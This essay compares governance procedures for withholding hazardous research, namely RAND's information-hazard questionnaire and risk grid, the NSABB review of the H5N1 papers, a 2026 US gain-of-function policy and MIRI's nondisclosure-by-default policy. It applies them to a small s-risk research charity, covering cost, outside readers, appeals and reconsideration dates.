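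The lead researcher answers the first ten questions while drafting a proposal, usually in under half an hour. The first is whether the project is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known type, or amplify an existing hazard. A researcher who answers no can skip most of the questions about risk, provided the Center's leadership agrees. If the answer is yes or maybe, the researcher describes the information, the harm it might do, who could exploit it and how severe the harm would be. The researcher also proposes ways to reduce the risk and a plan for sharing the results. Other questions cover benefits, such as using the information to counter the same harm, and any unrelated benefits people would lose if the Center dropped or restricted the work.

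If the leadership approves the project, the researcher answers the other 16 questions within eight weeks of starting and no later than the midpoint. By then the team has a better idea of what it is likely to find. Answering takes about an hour. Four questions ask how likely various risks are, on a scale from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain). Others ask how well existing measures could prevent misuse, detect it early or identify the culprit. Few researchers are experts on such measures, so they may answer "I don't know", and the leadership looks more closely at the answers to these questions.

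The team also scores the possible consequences from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). It averages each set of scores, converts the averages into a final score for likelihood and another for consequences, and looks up the pair in a five-by-five grid. The grid places the project in one of four groups:

| Risk group | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Low | Do the research, with no restrictions |
| Intermediate | Do the research, but publish it without hazardous details such as methods or sensitive data |
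| High | Do the research, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

In one example, a project scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences, which puts it in the intermediate group. The team completes both forms again before publication, in case the work has produced an unexpected hazard.

The leadership makes the final decision and can depart from the grid. In a new, severe or difficult case, it can convene a review board of internal and outside experts, but the board only advises. Atanda and colleagues do not describe a way for researchers to appeal.

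They warn that the grid is unreliable for unlikely catastrophes. It puts probabilities of 0.01% and 1% in the same likelihood category, although for harms of the same size, the expected harm is 100 times greater at 1%. They recommend especially careful judgment in such cases, perhaps with a direct calculation of expected value. The worst s-risks would fall in this part of the grid, so CLR would probably find the questions more useful than the scores. RAND staff tried the questions in a tabletop exercise and on some of their own projects. Such trials can show that researchers can answer the questions, but not that the answers lead to better decisions.

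### The H5N1 bird flu papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) is a board of outside reviewers that advises the US government. In autumn 2011, it reviewed two finished papers on whether H5N1 bird flu could spread between mammals and had to decide what to recommend about them. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies.

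The board wanted the public to know the main finding, that the virus could become a pandemic threat, but feared someone could use the details to cause harm. In December it recommended that the journals publish the papers without those details. The advice was not binding, but the NIH agreed with it and both journals held the papers back, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that the journals also agreed in principle to remove the details, on the condition that the government find a way to give the full results to scientists who needed them.

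At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data and clarified their results. The participants supported full publication, according to the medical news site MDedge. The two researchers then revised their papers, and the US government called the board back for a closed meeting on 29 and 30 March. Members questioned the authors, heard from flu researchers, journal editors and security experts, and received a classified briefing.

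This time the board voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after some further scientific clarification. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The board favored unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term danger, or the danger was so great that no benefit could justify it.

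The majority thought the revised papers did not make misuse possible in the near term. They also thought the results could improve virus monitoring and vaccine planning, and that withholding them could damage the international cooperation that pandemic preparedness depends on. The six dissenters thought that someone could directly misuse the information in Fouchier's paper and that its benefits were unlikely to come soon. They also worried that health officials might focus on the laboratory results and miss more important changes in the wild virus.

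*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The reversal shows the value of letting authors answer their reviewers, though it does not prove that the first recommendation was wrong, because both the papers and the evidence had changed in the meantime. The 12-to-6 vote shows that experts who have read the same paper and heard the same briefing can disagree about whether it is dangerous, so a group cannot expect outside review to settle every case. The board published the dissenters' reasons, so people outside the closed meeting could at least see what the disagreement was about.

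The case also exposed two weaknesses in reviewing papers this late. The board said that such dangers should be identified early in the research. And in March there was still no workable way to give sensitive results only to people who needed them, so removing the details would have kept them from public health researchers as well as from anyone planning to misuse them.

### United States policy in 2026

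The US government now concentrates on reviewing research before funding it. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced a 2024 policy on 20 July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This is research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society.

Research that might meet that definition has to pass two reviews. The lead researcher and a committee at the same institution first assess the risks and benefits. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. A single national review body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. The body has to name its members, confirm they have no conflicts and report publicly on its recommendations every year. Most proposals will never reach the body,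 so it may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers say their work poses no such risk. After a false declaration, researchers and institutions can lose their federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The policy counts information hazards as one kind of serious harm, but it leaves publication decisions mostly to journals. It suggests, but does not require, that editors consider stricter review for manuscripts on potentially dangerous research.

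Federal agencies had until 18 October to set up the national review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions. Federally funded research that might meet the definition remains suspended until agencies have issued the guidance and the review system exists. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes ASM, a society of microbiologists, objecting that such broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The rules do not yet cover privately funded research at institutions that receive no federal life-science money, though a government working group is to consider wider controls.

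These rules would not cover a charity that studies bargaining between AI systems, even if it had federal funding, so the charity would have to create its own review procedure if it wanted one.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, took a much simpler approach. In November 2018, Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. NSABB presumes the opposite, that a paper should be published unless there is a strong reason to restrict it.

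Soares gave several reasons in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. MIRI's staff were trying to resolve basic confusions about how advanced AI would work, and they feared that success might also help people build more powerful systems. They thought their half-formed ideas would be little use to outsiders, and that they would progress faster without having to explain their work or defend their intuitions to a wide audience. Soares also wrote that researchers could think more freely if they did not have to decide whether an idea was safe until someone wanted to share it beyond their colleagues.

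Some of these reasons concern danger and others convenience, so MIRI's policy covered both hazardous results and unfinished ideas. Outsiders could not tell which reason applied to a particular result, as with CLR's unpublished work, but MIRI at least stated its default publicly.

In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research push behind the policy, begun in 2017, had largely failed. Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in that research to make it the main focus. In January 2024 MIRI said it would put policy work and public communication ahead of technical research. It had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time without an international halt to developing the most advanced AI.

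Secrecy may have had nothing to do with the failure of MIRI's research program, since the problem was very hard and many open programs fail too. But secrecy gave outsiders little chance to spot problems early, and donors had to wait for MIRI's own assessment. Other researchers also learned little about which approaches MIRI had tried and why they had not worked, although failed ideas are often safe to publish.

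### Five features compared

The table compares these cases on five features that would help outsiders trust a decision to withhold research. The first two columns after the feature column describe biosecurity procedures for information or funding. The H5N1 column describes how the board handled the two papers in practice.

| Feature | RAND framework | US policy, 2026 | H5N1 review, 2011–2012 | MIRI, from 2018 |
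|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written criteria | Yes, 26 questions and a grid | Yes, definitions of banned and reviewable research | Yes, a general test for restricting publication | A default, with no detailed public criteria |
| Reviewers independent of the authors | Optional, and only as advisers | Yes, with conflict-of-interest rules | Yes | None announced |
| Recorded reasons | On the forms, plus an internal log if the institution wants one | Records for auditors and an annual public report | Yes, published with the dissent | For the policy, but not for each decision |
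| Date for reconsideration | At the end of the project, but not after a decision to withhold | Yearly for approved projects; every four years for the policy | None fixed, but the board met again after revisions | None announced |
| Appeal | None described | None described | No formal route, but the authors revised their papers and answered questions | None announced |

In all four cases, the weakest point is the researchers' ability to appeal. The H5N1 researchers came closest to having an appeal, and they had advantages that a junior researcher at a small charity would lack, including two prominent journals waiting to publish and the support of an international meeting.

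None of the four sets a date for reconsidering a decision to withhold a result. RAND's second assessment happens before publication, and the American policy's yearly checks apply to ongoing research. A withheld paper could therefore stay secret indefinitely simply because nobody has a reason to reconsider the decision.

The 2019 checklist from the Effective Altruism Foundation, CLR's former parent, would count as written criteria. But authors applied it to their own work, and it had none of the other four features.

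### What a ten-person charity could afford

Written criteria would take very little time to apply. If CLR had put all 15 of its listed outputs for 2026 through both rounds of RAND's forms, its authors would have spent at most about 45 hours on them in total, by RAND's estimates. A shorter form would probably be enough for research unrelated to pathogens. Gifts from Open Philanthropy, one of CLR's funders, helped pay for RAND's framework.

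Recording reasons would take just as little effort. Someone could log each unpublished draft with a sentence on why it is unpublished, whether because it may be dangerous, because it is unfinished, or because the author has more important work to do. CLR could then tell donors how many drafts it was withholding as hazardous. The log could also include a date for reconsidering each draft, perhaps a year later, and the name of the person responsible.

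Independent review is harder. CLR has six researchers, so if one writes a draft, the other five could form a committee as large as the American policy requires. But they would all be close colleagues of the author, and some might have worked on the draft. A charity of this size could instead ask one or two outsiders to read only the drafts that somebody flags as possibly hazardous.

If that happens five times a year, paying two readers £500 each to spend a day on each draft would cost £5,000 a year. That is about 0.2% of what CLR spent in 2024, and around 5% of the Center for Reducing Suffering's much smaller budget. Money is probably a smaller obstacle than finding people who understand the subject, have no ties to the organization and will keep the draft confidential. The added risk of a leak would be small, about 2% per draft if each reader has a 1% chance of leaking it.

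An appeal could go to one trustee who had no part in the original decision. Both an author who wants to publish and a colleague who thinks the organization is about to release something dangerous should be able to appeal. Appeals would be rare, so they would take little time overall. In a group of ten, however, the author may be appealing against a director who also decides whether to renew their contract. An outside reader with a duty to tell the trustees about any disagreement would give the author some protection.

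A charity could also prove that a secret paper existed without showing it to anyone. niplav, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, sketched a scheme in which a researcher gives a third party a cryptographic hash of a dangerous document. A hash is a short code computed from the text. In practice nobody can turn the code back into the text, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. If the document later becomes public, the third party can check that it matches the hash.

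In the full scheme, researchers would also earn rewards for keeping dangerous ideas to themselves. This might encourage people to go looking for such ideas. niplav and a co-author, who had spent only a few hours on the scheme, thought it would probably do more harm than good in biosecurity, though they favored it for research that makes AI more capable. Without the rewards, the basic technique could still help when a group invents secret papers to impress donors. It would show that the group had written something by a certain date, though not that the work was any good.

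### When there is no recipe to remove

These procedures work best when the danger comes from specific details. The H5N1 board at first recommended publishing the warning without the information that might help someone act on it. But if CLR took the method out of a paper on AI threats, readers would still learn that someone might use such threats. Publishing without the hazardous details, the intermediate option in RAND's framework, therefore does little to reduce an attention hazard such as the one CLR worries about.

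NSABB's test would also be a poor fit. A general essay about s-risks contains nothing that anyone could directly misuse in the near term, so it would pass unless the possible harm was so great that no benefit could justify it. This could mean that CLR worries too much about salience, since biologists regularly publish general warnings about pandemics, or that a test designed for laboratory results overlooks the harm of giving people ideas. The H5N1 case doesn't settle this, because both sides of the board agreed that the general finding should be public.

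Expert review is limited in a similar way. Flu researchers could judge whether Fouchier's data would help someone make a dangerous virus, but a review board for s-risk research would also have to predict how audiences would react to the work. It would therefore need at least one member who knows how journalists or extremists pick up ideas.

The H5N1 board published its reasoning, but if an s-risk group published its reasons for withholding a particular draft, it could make people curious about the idea. It would be safer to record the specific reasons internally and publish only totals. Atanda and colleagues similarly recommend that institutions consider releasing aggregate figures.

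RAND's first question, whether a project would amplify an existing hazard, would still be useful because it covers drawing attention to a hazard as well as adding new information. Reviewers could then ask who is likely to read the piece, how many of those readers already know the idea, and whether a duller title or a specialist journal would reach the people who need it without reaching many others. They could also still use RAND's option of sharing results only with selected people, although one expert who advised on the framework warned that information is very hard to control once the government has it.

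Setting a date to reconsider a withheld draft may be even more useful for an attention hazard than for a recipe. Instructions for making a dangerous virus could stay dangerous for decades, but an idea loses most of its power to draw new attention once many people are discussing it. A draft on AI systems threatening each other might be worth withholding when almost nobody has thought about the subject, but harmless a few years later because others have published the same idea. The organization will notice this change only if someone looks at the draft again.
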